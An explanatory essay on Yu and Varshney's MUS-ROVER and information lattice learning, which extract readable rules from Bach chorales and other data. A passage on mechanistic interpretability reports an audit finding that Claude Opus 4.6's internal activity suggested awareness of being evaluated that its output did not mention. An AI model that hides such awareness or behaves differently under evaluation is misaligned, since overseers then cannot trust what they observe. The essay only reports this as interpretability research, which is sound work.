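# MUS-ROVER and information lattice learning: Haizi Yu and Lav Varshney's work on human-readable rules

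## Why Yu and Varshney learn readable rules instead of explaining black boxes

MUS-ROVER and information lattice learning (ILL) are related methods by which a computer learns rules from data and presents them in a form that people can read. Haizi Yu and Lav Varshney developed both with several co-authors, starting at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Yu was Varshney's graduate student. *Learning Interpretable Musical Compositional Rules and Traces* (Yu, Varshney and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier method, MUS-ROVER, as a system that extracts rules of composition from Johann Sebastian Bach's hymn settings. *Towards Deep Interpretability (MUS-ROVER II)* (Yu and Varshney, 2017) presents a version that produces customisable syllabi for people learning those rules. ILL generalises the method to other data, such as chemical formulae and images of handwritten digits, and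 *Information Lattice Learning* (Yu, Evans and Varshney, 2023) gives the fullest account of it.

The general method grew out of the musical one. In *(Re)discovering Laws of Music Theory Using Information Lattice Learning*, Yu, Varshney and colleagues (2022) recall that their work on music led them, at first unknowingly, to a generalisation of an idea that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, presented in London in 1950. Yu and Varshney have since left Illinois. *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning* (Yu and Varshney, June 2026) lists Yu at the company Kocree and Varshney at both Kocree and the AI Innovation Institute at Stony Brook University. Kocree uses features of ILL in software for composing music together, according to *(Re)discovering music theory*, a University of Illinois article (O'Boyle, 2023).

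### A rule as a histogram

A chorale is a Lutheran hymn, which Bach set for four voices, from soprano at the top through alto and tenor to bass. The voices mostly move together, so a chorale reads as a succession of four-note chords. This relatively uniform rhythm is one reason researchers, including Yu and Varshney, use the chorales to study harmony. Theorists also wrote down the rules of this style long ago, so anyone can check a program's findings against a textbook. MUS-ROVER received only the pitch and duration of each note, with every piece transposed to C.

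Western music divides the octave into twelve notes, and musicians group all the Cs, high or low, into one "pitch class", all the Ds into another, and so on. If you sort every soprano note in the chorales into these twelve classes and draw a bar for each class's share, seven bars are tall (C, D, E, F, G, A and B) and the other five are small. A musician recognises at once that the soprano keeps mostly to a diatonic scale, the seven notes of the white piano keys.

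That picture is a rule in Yu and Varshney's sense. *Human Evaluation of Interpretability* (2020), which they wrote with the music professor Heinrich Taube and the sociologist James Evans, defines every MUS-ROVER rule as a histogram of this type. Each histogram is based on a partition, which is a decision to treat some different things as the same, and its bars show how much of the music falls in each group. Such a rule is soft, meaning that it forbids nothing. Here, the five small bars show how often Bach went outside the scale.

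Both systems rely mainly on two quantities from information theory, entropy and KL divergence. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Twelve equally common pitch classes have an entropy of log₂ 12, about 3.58 bits, while seven have log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits. Yu and Varshney read low entropy as a sign that a rule is nearly deterministic and easy to remember. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence of a soprano who uses seven pitch classes equally from a random player who uses all twelve equally is log₂ (12/7), about 0.78 bits. MUS-ROVER's "student" is the half of the program that generates music under the rules learned so far, and Yu and Varshney use KL divergence to measure how far its chords still are from Bach's.

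### The case for readable models

A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can read both its results and how it reaches them. Post hoc interpretability means making a separate explanation for a model after training, usually because the model is a black box, such as a large neural network whose internal numbers nobody can read directly. Yu and Varshney want intrinsic interpretability, and their reasons have changed little since 2016.

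Yu and Varshney grant that deep networks can discover useful features in raw data without anyone specifying them. In the 2016 paper, they object that these features are "implicit and non-symbolic", so someone has to work out afterwards what they mean, and often cannot. If a network groups chords, an analyst might recognise one group as the dominant seventh because that chord is already in the textbooks. But if no theorist has ever named the group, the analyst has nothing to recognise and no known answer to check an interpretation against. In 2023, Yu and colleagues argued that when a program finds a new cluster in a space it has learned, people can understand the cluster only by interpreting the space itself, which is what they couldn't read in the first place. Yu and Varshney care most about these cases, where interpretation after the fact fails, because they want to discover knowledge.

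I think the argument holds, though it gives ILL a smaller advantage than it may seem to. 

Anyone can check the count in an ILL rule by sorting the chords again, adding up the shares, and seeing whether the bars come out the same. This doesn't show whether an unfamiliar rule means anything musically, and musicians have no textbook that would tell them. Yu and colleagues concede at the end of the 2023 paper that making sense of new discoveries is an open question.

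Their other main argument is that a model can perform a task well without helping people understand it. A music program may classify concertos, or write new ones in a master's style, without anyone learning from it what makes a concerto a concerto or which rules a novice composer should follow. ILL therefore searches for a few simple rules that are enough to rebuild the data reasonably well, rather than aiming for a low classification error.

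When simplicity and fidelity conflict, Yu and Varshney choose simplicity. This is easy to defend for teaching and composing, since a student who follows a handful of rules and is otherwise free will write things Bach did not, which may be welcome. It is harder to defend for someone who needs to know what a particular system will do, because a simple summary can leave out the rare behaviour that matters. Yu and Varshney also accept that some data may follow no simple rules. In that case, they say, ILL will find no rule below the chosen entropy limit, and people will have to study the case individually.

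The rules should be readable to people with expertise in the subject, not to everyone. Yu and colleagues compare them to Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use for particle interactions, which very few people besides Feynman understood at first. The program finds seven tall bars in the soprano histogram without any concept of a diatonic scale, so a musician has to recognize the scale and name it. The authors later tested this standard on students with entry-level training in music and computing.

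Varshney also uses a distinction from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. A model is inscrutable if inspecting it does not lead to understanding, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but it rests on statistical relationships that make no sense to them. In a September 2025 talk, *The Information Lattice Transform*, Varshney argued that most work on interpretable AI deals only with inscrutability, whereas nonintuitiveness calls for a satisfying explanation of why the rules are what they are. ILL gives only part of that explanation. It records how it formed each group, for instance by ignoring octaves, but this does not explain why Bach's sopranos favour seven notes. In 2026, Yu and Varshney described the rules as observational summaries, which do not specify causes without further assumptions.

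### Tom, Jerry and the two pianos

The 2023 paper illustrates the case with a small invented example. Tom and Jerry each have a twelve-key piano, and they play at the same time, one note each. A 12-by-12 grid records how often each pair of notes occurs, with Tom's keys on one axis and Jerry's on the other. Jerry always plays the higher key, and Tom plays only black keys, so all the data lie above the diagonal and form five columns, one for each black key. The authors count the region above the diagonal and the five columns as six patterns that people see easily.

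They then ran k-means, which groups nearby points into clusters, on the raw data and on versions transformed by four common methods: PCA, Isomap, UMAP and an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it). They scored each cluster against each pattern with the Jaccard index, the number of points the two share divided by the number that belong to either. A perfect match scores 1. If a pattern and a cluster have ten points each and share five, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. ILL recovers all six patterns exactly, but no k-means cluster reached 0.5 for any of them. The best score for the region above the diagonal was 0.48, with Isomap, and the best for any column was 0.26, with the autoencoder.

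K-means fails because it groups points by distance, so it tends to split a tall column into pieces and to join points from neighbouring columns. It also groups only the data that are present, so it doesn't show that one half of the grid is empty, which is the interesting fact about Jerry. PCA finds a direction that accounts for 80% of the variance, but that direction is 0.48 times Jerry's key plus 0.87 times Tom's, and it is hard to say what such a mixture would mean to a musician.

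Even so, the comparison favors ILL. ILL starts with simple functions, including one that selects a single coordinate and another, argsort, that puts coordinates in order of size. Selecting Tom's coordinate divides the grid into twelve columns, and ordering the two coordinates separates the squares where Jerry is higher from the rest. All six patterns are thus available to ILL before it sees any notes, and the learning step only has to pick them out. K-means had no such help. The six patterns also came from theories of human perception and innate knowledge, not from asking a panel of people what they saw in the grid. The perfect score therefore shows the value of suitable starting functions, but it is little evidence of how well ILL searches.

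Yu and colleagues would not regard this as much of an objection, because they build such priors in deliberately. They argue that without human-like priors a program will struggle to form the groups that people form, however much data it has. They draw the functions from what psychologists call Core Knowledge, a basic grasp of number, arithmetic and geometry that infants seem to share, and use the same functions for music and chemistry. That is a reasonable answer if the functions really are general. The two pianos cannot show whether they are, because their patterns happen to fit the functions so neatly. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of priors determines the vocabulary ILL can use in its explanations, and that no single vocabulary suits all data or all readers.

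In their 2026 version of the example, Yu and Varshney make the playing less strict, so that Jerry has the higher key with probability 0.97 and Tom plays a black key with probability 0.83. A cluster would only mark out the region, while the rule also gives the share of notes that fall there and so allows for exceptions.

### Explaining trained networks from the inside

Researchers who study large language models mostly cannot follow Yu and Varshney's advice, because the networks already exist and do things that no readable model can do. Instead they try to explain trained networks by examining their internal activity, a field known as mechanistic interpretability. The field's most ambitious aim has been to explain fully how a network works, but two leading teams have recently moved away from that aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported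 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution they could measure. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there used to concentrate on breaking networks into understandable components, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

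This seems to support Yu and Varshney only in part, because some of Lindsey's reasons make post hoc explanation more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. A readable model of Bach doesn't help with either task. The term "white-box" can also mislead. Lindsey uses it for methods that inspect the internal activity of a network that remains largely unreadable, whereas Varshney calls ILL "white-box AI" because people are supposed to be able to read all of it.

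A recent tool offers a partial check on explanations when there is no known answer to compare them with. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in text, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that text. A description that permits a good reconstruction must carry some information about the original. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, however, so the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of being evaluated, though its output did not mention this. Post hoc explanation of something new is therefore possible, but it needs more checking than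 a rule about chords, which can be checked by recounting them.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire makes a more direct challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of one image network made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. If this holds widely, the claim that deep features are implicit is much weaker. Cammarata offers it as a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that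 researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Varshney's claims for ILL have grown. *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning* (2024) made the fairly narrow proposal of using ILL instead of large language models to compress data while preserving its meaning. In the 2025 talk, Varshney presented ILL as a path to artificial general intelligence distinct from building ever larger networks. Varshney is also co-founder and chief executive of Kocree, and so has a commercial interest in the method. The main published tests concern chorales, two-element compounds and handwritten digits, a far narrower range of work than large networks now do, and they give little reason to expect ILL to replace those networks.

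In 2023 Yu and colleagues suggested also using ILL to analyse black-box models, such as the Go program AlphaGo or the attention matrices of language models, which record how strongly a model draws on each word when it processes another. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis by December 2026. The group's June 2026 paper does not list it among the directions for future work, and *Information Lattice Transform* (2025), the paper behind Varshney's talk, instead suggests work on physical simulation and digital twins, which are computer models of real systems. Attention matrices would be a natural place to start. Each is a grid of weights much like the one for the two pianos, and ILL's starting functions can already express a pattern such as "draws on the previous word", which is a simple difference between two positions. The rest of a network's internal activity would be harder to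 analyse because it consists of long lists of numbers, and asking which coordinate in a list is larger has no obvious meaning.

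## How MUS-ROVER learns rules from Bach's chorales

MUS-ROVER learns rules one at a time by comparing Bach's chords with chords it generates. The 2016 version covers single chords and pairs of successive chords. MUS-ROVER II, from 2017, adds longer contexts and sorts the rules into families.

### From hymns to features

The input is 370 chorales. The program stores each one as a matrix with four rows, for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, and a column for each short unit of time. The entries are MIDI numbers, a standard code for pitch in which middle C is 60 and each semitone adds 1. Each column is a four-note chord, such as (76, 72, 67, 60), a C major chord with E at the top. A long note fills several columns with the same number.

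A piano has 88 keys, which gives 88⁴ possible chords for four voices, or nearly 60 million. Nobody could learn much from a table of how often each one occurs, so MUS-ROVER works with features. Each feature combines a "window", which selects some of the voices, with a "descriptor", which performs simple arithmetic on their pitches. In the chord above, the window for soprano and bass selects 76 and 60. The descriptor subtracts one from the other to get 16 semitones, then takes the remainder after division by 12, which is 4, a major third. This feature is the interval between soprano and bass, ignoring octaves.

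In 2016, Yu and colleagues designed five descriptors by hand and had the program list the windows. Four voices allow 15 windows. Two of the descriptors, exact pitch and pitch class, work on all 15. The other three are the order of the voices from low to high, the interval, and the interval ignoring octaves. These need at least two voices, so they work on only 11 windows. That makes 2 × 15 + 3 × 11 = 63 features, and so 63 rules about single chords.

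In the doctoral dissertation *Automatic Concept Learning via Information Lattices*, Yu (2019) sorts these rules from lowest to highest entropy. The eleven rules about the order of the voices come first, because a higher voice almost always sings a higher note. For soprano and bass, the entropy rounds to 0.000 bits. The soprano's pitch class has an entropy of 2.93 bits, slightly more than for a choice among seven equally common notes. The complete chord comes last with 10.09 bits, as uncertain as a choice among about 1,100 equally common chords.

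### The student and the teacher

The student starts with every chord equally likely. In each round, the teacher compares the student's chords with Bach's on every feature and picks one on which they differ a lot. Bach's distribution for that feature becomes a constraint, and the program refits the student to satisfy it along with all the earlier ones. In round k of the 2016 version, the teacher solves this problem:

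maximise s(b_φ, p_φ) over all features φ not yet learned, except the complete chord

Here b_φ is the feature's distribution in Bach, and p_φ is its distribution in the student's chords after k − 1 rounds. The score s is higher when the KL divergence of Bach from the student is large and when Bach's distribution has low entropy. The parameter alpha sets the balance between the two. Without the exception for the complete chord, the teacher could give the student Bach's whole table of chords in the first round.

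The student then solves a second problem:

maximise S_q(p) = (1 − Σ p(x)^q) / (q − 1), subject to A_i p = b_i for i = 1, …, k

In this formula, p(x) is the probability of chord x. The matrix A_i adds up the probabilities within each group of rule i, and b_i lists the shares that Bach gives those groups. S_q is the Tsallis entropy, a family of measures that approaches ordinary (Shannon) entropy as q approaches 1. Yu mainly uses q = 2 because the problem then reduces to minimizing the sum of squared probabilities, which is standard least squares.

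The student maximises entropy to avoid adding preferences that the rules do not require. Suppose there are two voices with three possible pitches each, which gives nine pairs. The soprano is higher in three pairs, equal to the other voice in three, and lower in three. If Bach's shares for these groups are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the refitted student spreads each share evenly within its group, so each pair gets 0.30 in the first group, 0.03 in the second and about 0.003 in the third. Another student could satisfy the rule by putting the whole 0.90 on one pair, but the rule does not distinguish between pairs in the same group, so it gives no basis for favouring one.

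This justification fits Shannon entropy better than the least-squares version when rules overlap. For example, suppose two voices can each sing one of two notes, and two rules make each voice sing its usual note 90% of the time. The Shannon student treats the voices as independent, so both sing their unusual note 1% of the time. The least-squares student gives this outcome zero probability, although neither rule forbids it. Yu acknowledges that Shannon entropy is easier to interpret and chooses q = 2 because it is easier to compute.

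### From one chord to the next

Many rules of composition concern movement between chords. To learn these, MUS-ROVER uses n-grams, models that predict the next item from the n − 1 items before it. It runs them on features of chords, such as the interval between soprano and bass, because most contexts made of complete chords would be too rare to learn from. If octaves are ignored, soprano and bass can form only 12 intervals, which allows 144 possible moves from one to the next. Even a chord that occurs once in the chorales shares its soprano–bass interval with many others, and the program can learn from all of them.

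The 2016 system stops at pairs of chords. Its two-chord student starts from the one-chord rules, and each new two-chord rule overwrites the one-chord rule for the same feature. Yu and colleagues recovered the ban on parallel octaves this way. Teachers tell students not to let two voices move from one octave to another, because the voices then lose their independence. In single chords, Bach often puts soprano and bass an octave apart, but straight after an octave the share of octaves drops sharply. This drop is easy to miss without comparing the histograms for the two cases. Sevenths and seconds become more common after an octave, which Yu and colleagues attribute to passing and neighbour notes, where a voice moves briefly by step.

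Another two-chord rule concerns the tritone, a tense interval of six semitones. Textbooks teach students to resolve it to a third or a sixth, and in the chorales the soprano and bass mostly do so. But the fifth most common interval to follow is the minor seventh, which is not a resolution. In the authors' example, the soprano holds F while the bass drops from B to G, before the music resolves to E over C. They compare this to an "escape tone", which prolongs the tension, and Yu's dissertation calls it a new finding. It may be new as a statistic about tritones, but B, F and G all belong to the dominant seventh chord on G, so a theorist could also describe the example as the bass moving within a familiar chord.

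### Fast rules and memorable rules

A list of 63 histograms is hard to study, and there are far more two-chord rules. The loop also gives an order for reading the rules, which Yu and colleagues call a rule-learning trace. They judge a trace by its efficiency and its memorability. Efficiency is the number of rules the student needs to come within a KL divergence of 0.005 of Bach's complete chords. Memorability is the average entropy of those rules, with a lower average meaning easier rules. They ran the one-chord loop for 20 rounds at three settings of alpha.

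| Alpha | What the trace begins with | Rules needed | Average entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The order of two voices at a time | Not reached in 20 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | The order of the voices, then the exact pitches of soprano, tenor and bass | 12 | 4.97 |
| 1.0 | The exact pitches of three voices at a time | 6 | 8.63 |

The rules at alpha 0.1 are easy to remember, but knowing that the soprano sings above the bass brings a student hardly any closer to Bach's style. At alpha 1.0 the student reaches that style in six rules by learning three-voice chords almost note by note. These rules average 8.63 bits, not far below the 10.09 bits of the complete chord, so learning them is close to memorising the chorales.

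The middle setting's average entropy understates how much a learner has to remember, because it doesn't account for the number of rules. Its twelve rules average 4.97 bits each, or about 60 bits in total, more than the 52 bits of the six difficult rules. The sum exaggerates the burden because the rules overlap, but a learner still has to remember all of them. Entropy is also only a stand-in for how hard the rules are to remember, since Yu and colleagues did not test how easily people remembered these traces.

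The overlap is visible in the traces. At alpha 0.5, the sixth rule closes a large gap between the student and Bach that remained after the first five. The eleventh rule, on the intervals between all four voices, adds almost nothing because the student already matched Bach on that feature after seven or eight rules.

### Families of rules in MUS-ROVER II

Yu and Varshney designed MUS-ROVER II partly to avoid such redundant lessons. It keeps the chorales, the matrices, the form of the rules and the student's optimisation problem. Its features come from chains of four operations: taking differences, sorting, taking remainders after division by 12, and reading off the order. The main changes are to the teacher, which now solves this problem:

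maximise D(p_φ ‖ b_φ), subject to:

- H(b_φ) ≤ δ
- φ is not coarser than any feature already learned
- D(p_φ ‖ b_φ) ≥ γ

D is the KL divergence and H is the entropy. The first condition excludes rules that are too hard for the current stage, and the other two exclude rules the student has effectively learned already.

The second condition relies on what Yu and Varshney call the conceptual hierarchy. A feature is coarser than another if it merges some of the other's groups. Someone who knows how often the soprano sings each exact pitch can add these up to get the share of each pitch class, so a separate lesson on pitch classes would be redundant. The program works out these relations before it is given any music. The order of all four voices, for instance, has 21 coarser features, such as the order of soprano and alto alone.

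The third condition relies on the informational hierarchy, which depends on the data. Here the student comes within γ of Bach on a feature it hasn't learned, as a side effect of learning other rules. One feature in the experiments compares the two gaps between soprano, alto and bass. The rule about voice order alone removes most of the difference between the student and Bach on this feature, even though the feature is not a coarser version of that rule. People would struggle to spot this kind of dependence by eye.

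Yu and Varshney also reversed the KL divergence, so the new teacher tends to find what Bach avoided. In the invented case of two voices with three pitches, the untrained student assigns one third to each of the three groups, while Bach's shares are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The divergence used in 2016, of Bach from the student, is 1.07 bits and comes from the group that Bach favours. The reversed divergence is 1.84 bits, of which 1.69 come from the group that Bach almost never uses. Yu defends the reversal by arguing that textbooks often state rules as prohibitions.

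### Choosing how far to look back

For rules about movement, MUS-ROVER II chooses both a feature and the length of its context. Yu and Varshney describe the options as a two-dimensional memory, a grid of n-gram lengths and features in which each cell holds a distribution. A good cell has low entropy, a large gap between student and Bach, and enough examples to be reliable. These aims conflict because a longer context often makes the next chord more predictable but provides fewer examples.

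The program handles scarce examples by mixing Bach's counts with the student's current belief. Suppose the student considers two outcomes equally likely, and this belief counts as much as ten examples. If Bach's music has only two relevant cases, and both have the first outcome, the estimate for that outcome rises to (2 + 5) / 12, or 0.58. With 200 such cases, it would be 205 / 210, or 0.98. A rare context therefore produces only a small gap between the estimate and the student's belief, and the teacher is unlikely to select it.

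Yu demonstrates this on the opening of one chorale, a C major chord lasting two columns and then a G major chord lasting three. The first rule selected for the next column concerns whether tenor and bass sing the same note, ignoring octaves. Of the top 20 rules, 12 use 5-grams, 5 use 4-grams and 3 use 2-grams, which Yu takes as a sign of long dependence on earlier columns. But a 5-gram looks back only four columns, here one of C major and three of G major, so the longer context mostly adds how long the G chord has lasted. This is useful information about rhythm but weak evidence of long-range musical memory.

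The program can use longer contexts. In a set of slides titled *MUS-ROVER*, Yu and Varshney follow it through ten rounds at the fourteenth chord of a piece, where it selects rules from 3-, 4-, 6-, 7- and 10-grams. These are individual examples and do not measure how well the rules predict what Bach wrote next.

### A syllabus for each learner

Johann Joseph Fux's famous counterpoint textbook, *Gradus ad Parnassum* (1725), is named for the path to Mount Parnassus, the home of the Muses. Yu and Varshney present MUS-ROVER II as a program that finds such paths for itself and can offer a different one to each learner. The learner sets the starting and final entropy limits, the size of the steps between them, and γ, the gap that counts as good enough. A person can also take the student's place and get feedback from the teacher.

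Yu compares a fast syllabus (γ = 0.5) with a slow one (γ = 0.1). Both begin with the order of the four voices. The fast syllabus continues with the soprano's scale, then the intervals between alto and tenor and between tenor and bass. The slow one reaches the scale only at rule 8, after six rules that mostly have no name in music theory. One of them takes the differences between the voices, then the differences between those differences, and identifies the larger. Yu considers most of these rules unimportant, but the fast syllabus misses the useful one about the gaps between soprano, alto and bass.

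The four rules that the two syllabi share agree with textbooks, and one of them reflects a subtle distinction. Bach uses the perfect fourth freely as a consonance between alto and tenor, but treats it as a dissonance between tenor and bass. Theorists likewise teach that a fourth above the bass is unstable. MUS-ROVER II found the distinction from pitches alone.

The comparison with human teaching is otherwise fairly loose. Like a university course, the program teaches fundamentals first and part-writing second. But Fux starts with two voices, one note against one note, and adds complications gradually, whereas MUS-ROVER II starts with all four voices and orders its lessons by statistics. Yu and Varshney did not teach one group of students from Fux and another from the program, so their results show that the syllabus is plausible but not that people learn better from it. Yu later compared the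 rules with a university syllabus, but only by the topics they cover.

### When rules contradict each other

The student's problem has a solution only if some distribution of chords satisfies every rule at once. There may be no such distribution when the rules were learned from different contexts. Yu, Li and Varshney (2017) address this in *Probabilistic Rule Realization and Selection* by letting the student break some of the rules.

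The obvious remedy is to stack all the rules into one system, Ap = b, and make the total squared error as small as possible. This usually satisfies every rule roughly and none exactly. A composer, the authors argue, would follow some rules strictly and drop others. They therefore give each bar of each histogram a weight and choose the chord probabilities p and the weights w together:

minimise (Ap − b)ᵀ diag(w) (Ap − b) + λ_p P(p) + λ_w Q(w)

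p and w must each be non-negative and add up to 1. The first term is the weighted error. The penalty P favours an even spread of probability over chords. One part of Q favours keeping or dropping a rule as a whole, and the other favours spreading weight over many bars. Without this second part, keeping one rule perfectly would be as good as keeping ten. The program solves for p with w fixed, then for w with p fixed, and repeats. It may not find the best solution overall, but the authors regard having several equally good answers as an advantage in music.

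They prove that when the selected rules are fully consistent and λ_p is zero, the program picks the consistent set with the most bars in total. In one of their two artificial tests, rules 1 and 2 agree with each other and have 80 + 50 = 130 bars, while rules 3 and 4 agree and have 60 + 60 = 120, so the program keeps rules 1 and 2. In the other test, the totals are 120 and 130, so it keeps rules 3 and 4. As λ_w grows, the program keeps more rules and accepts more error.

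The real test uses 16 rules that MUS-ROVER II produced for the next chord in a piece. Each voice can sing one of 54 pitches or rest, so there are 55⁴ possible chords, about 9 million. The program can handle this many because it groups chords that every rule treats alike. At low λ_w it keeps only rule 10, which has 1,540 of the 2,417 bars. As λ_w rises, it keeps seven rules with 2,166 bars, then seven rules with 2,312 bars and slightly more error, and at the highest setting all 16.

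Counting bars is an odd way to decide which rules matter, because it favours rules that divide the chords finely, whereas MUS-ROVER's teacher searches for rules that are simple enough to remember. Yu and colleagues use music theory to choose between the two sets of seven. They prefer the second set because it replaces a rule about the tenor with one about the bass, which listeners notice more, and replaces a small feature of the upper voices, which theory has no name for, with the interval between soprano and tenor. They suggest that the unnamed feature could be an artefact. They may be right, but Yu and Varshney argued for readable rules because a program might discover things no theorist has named, and the lack of a name doesn't show whether this feature is such a discovery.

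NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published three anonymous reviews of it. All three reviewers found much of the writing clear. One objected that the only application was niche, the techniques were standard, and the experiments examined the weights without testing the method on music. Another thought the simple linear model limited what the method could express and wanted more analysis of the rules in use. The third asked for a baseline and for other possible applications.

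The published paper answers some of these points. It suggests using the method to filter out faulty sensors whose readings contradict the rest. It argues that the partitions can be complex even though the equations are linear, and concedes that the linear weights may limit the model, a tradeoff made for readability. It also explains why standard methods for selecting variables don't directly apply. In ordinary regression, dropping a variable usually increases the error, while dropping a rule makes the others easier to satisfy. The paper doesn't resolve the objection about music, because it compares errors and selected rules but includes no chorale written under those rules for a musician to judge.

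## How information lattice learning builds and searches a hierarchy of abstractions

ILL keeps MUS-ROVER's loop but applies it to any signal, meaning a set of non-negative numbers attached to a finite set of points. The numbers can be the probabilities of chords, the brightness of pixels, or ones and zeros that mark which chemical formulae exist. ILL first builds a hierarchy of ways to group the points, without using any data. It then searches this hierarchy for a few simple rules that rebuild the signal.

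### The rules of a loaded die

In the 2023 paper, Yu and colleagues explain the main terms with a loaded die whose faces, from 1 to 6, have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

A partition sorts the faces into groups, with each face in exactly one group. One partition separates the odd faces from the even ones, another separates the small faces (1 to 4) from the large ones (5 and 6), and a third pairs the faces as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Projection turns the signal into a rule by adding the probabilities in each group. The odd faces get 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the even faces get 0.4, while the small faces get 0.7 and the large ones get 0.3.

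The pairs are finer than the small–large partition, because merging 1–2 with 3–4 gives the small faces. The odd–even partition is neither finer nor coarser than either of these. Any two partitions have a join, the coarsest partition that keeps all the distinctions of both. Crossing odd–even with small–large gives the join {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, {6}. Any two partitions also have a meet, the finest partition that is at least as coarse as both. The meet of odd–even and small–large puts all six faces in one group, because 1 shares a group with 3 (both odd), 3 with 4 (both small), and so on. A partition lattice is a collection of partitions that contains the join and meet of any two of its members. Projecting the signal onto each partition in this lattice gives the information lattice.

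Lifting goes from rules back to a signal. Many dice satisfy both the odd–even rule and the small–large rule. Faces 1 and 3 could have anything from 0.3 to 0.6 between them, split in any way. ILL chooses the most uniform die, the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Maximising Shannon entropy instead gives almost the same answer:

| Face | Original | Least-squares lifting | Shannon lifting |
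|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.142 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.183 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.12 |

Both versions satisfy the two rules exactly and nearly match the original probabilities of faces 5 and 6. But in the original die, face 3 is three times as likely as face 1. Neither rule separates these faces, so lifting gives them equal probabilities. There is also a smaller error because the rules do not fix the total probabilities of the four groups in the join. Under least squares, faces 1 and 3 together get 0.417 instead of 0.4. A rule on the join would correct this total but leave the two faces equal.

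Yu and colleagues compare projection and lifting to Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into simple waves and adds them up again. Yu and Varshney call the method the "information lattice transform" in their 2025 paper. The comparison is fairly loose, because a full set of Fourier waves reproduces the original exactly, whereas ILL finds a small set of rules that may overlap and that together usually only approximate the original.

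### What ILL takes from Shannon

In *The Lattice Theory of Information*, a 1950 talk printed in 1953, Shannon considered what information is, having dealt with how to measure its amount in his 1948 paper. An English text and its Morse code version contain the same information, because you can recover either from the other. Shannon treated all such translations as a single "information element". He placed an element x below an element y if knowing y leaves no uncertainty about x, written H(x|y) = 0. On the die, knowing which pair came up tells you whether the face was small or large, so small–large lies below the pairs.

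For a countable set of outcomes, each of Shannon's elements amounts to a partition with probabilities attached. ILL keeps Shannon's ordering but separates the partitions from their probabilities. Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018), in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, argue that this separation makes learning possible. Shannon assumed that the probabilities were known. ILL builds the partitions without probabilities and then learns the probabilities from data, so it can use the same partitions for many data sets.

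The 2024 paper, *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning*, returns the idea to communication, treating projection as lossy compression and lifting as decompression. (It also swaps the words "join" and "meet", which may confuse anyone who reads both papers.) Its main result is that, for one family of codes, sending a rough description first and the details later takes no extra bits. Suppose you want to say which two of four items come first, and in what order. Naming the two takes log₂ 6 bits, about 2.58, and ordering them takes 1 more. The total is log₂ 12, the same as sending everything at once. Yu and Varshney leave the proof for ILL in general, and any demonstration that it compresses better than other methods, to future work.

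### Building the lattice without data

Ideally, ILL would search every possible partition, but the number of partitions grows too quickly with the size of the set. This number, called the Bell number, is 203 for the six faces of a die and 4,213,597 for twelve pitch classes. The grid for Tom and Jerry's pianos has 144 squares, so listing all its partitions is infeasible.

Most of them would also be useless as explanations. For example, the partition {1, 4, 6}, {2, 5}, {3} of the die has groups with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and lifting this one rule recovers the original die exactly. But the faces in each group have nothing in common except their probability, so the rule doesn't explain anything. ILL excludes partitions like this one, losing some accuracy to get rules that people can read.

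ILL therefore generates partitions from a short list of seeds. Some seeds are functions that select coordinates, sort them, find their order, add them, take their differences, or divide them by a whole number from 2 to 19 and keep either the quotient ("div") or the remainder ("mod"). The program chains these functions. For example, selecting the soprano and then applying mod 12 gives the soprano's pitch classes.

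The other seeds are symmetries, such as translations, rotations and reflections. Here two points belong to the same group if some sequence of permitted moves leads from one to the other. For example, the permitted moves might be shifting one voice by an octave, shifting all voices by a semitone, and swapping voices. Two semitone shifts turn the C major chord (67, 64, 60) into (69, 66, 62). Moving the middle note up an octave and the last note down an octave gives (69, 78, 50), and a swap gives (78, 69, 50), which is a D major chord. No sequence of these moves leads to the C minor chord (67, 63, 60). The moves therefore group the major triads together without anyone having to define a major triad. If reflection, which turns a chord upside down, is also allowed, major and minor triads belong to the same group.

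Each partition has a label that records how the program made it, and some have several labels because the program can make them in more than one way. For example, mod 12 and translation by 12 produce the same pitch classes. Yu and colleagues compare this to having two proofs of one theorem.

In the 2018 paper, Yu, Varshney and the mathematician Igor Mineyev supply the theory behind the symmetries. They prove that allowing more moves can merge groups but never split them, and that combining two sets of moves gives exactly the meet of their two partitions. The program can therefore merge overlapping groups from partitions it already has instead of tracing every point again, which saves a lot of work. In one run on four-voice chords, it computed 31,232 partitions.

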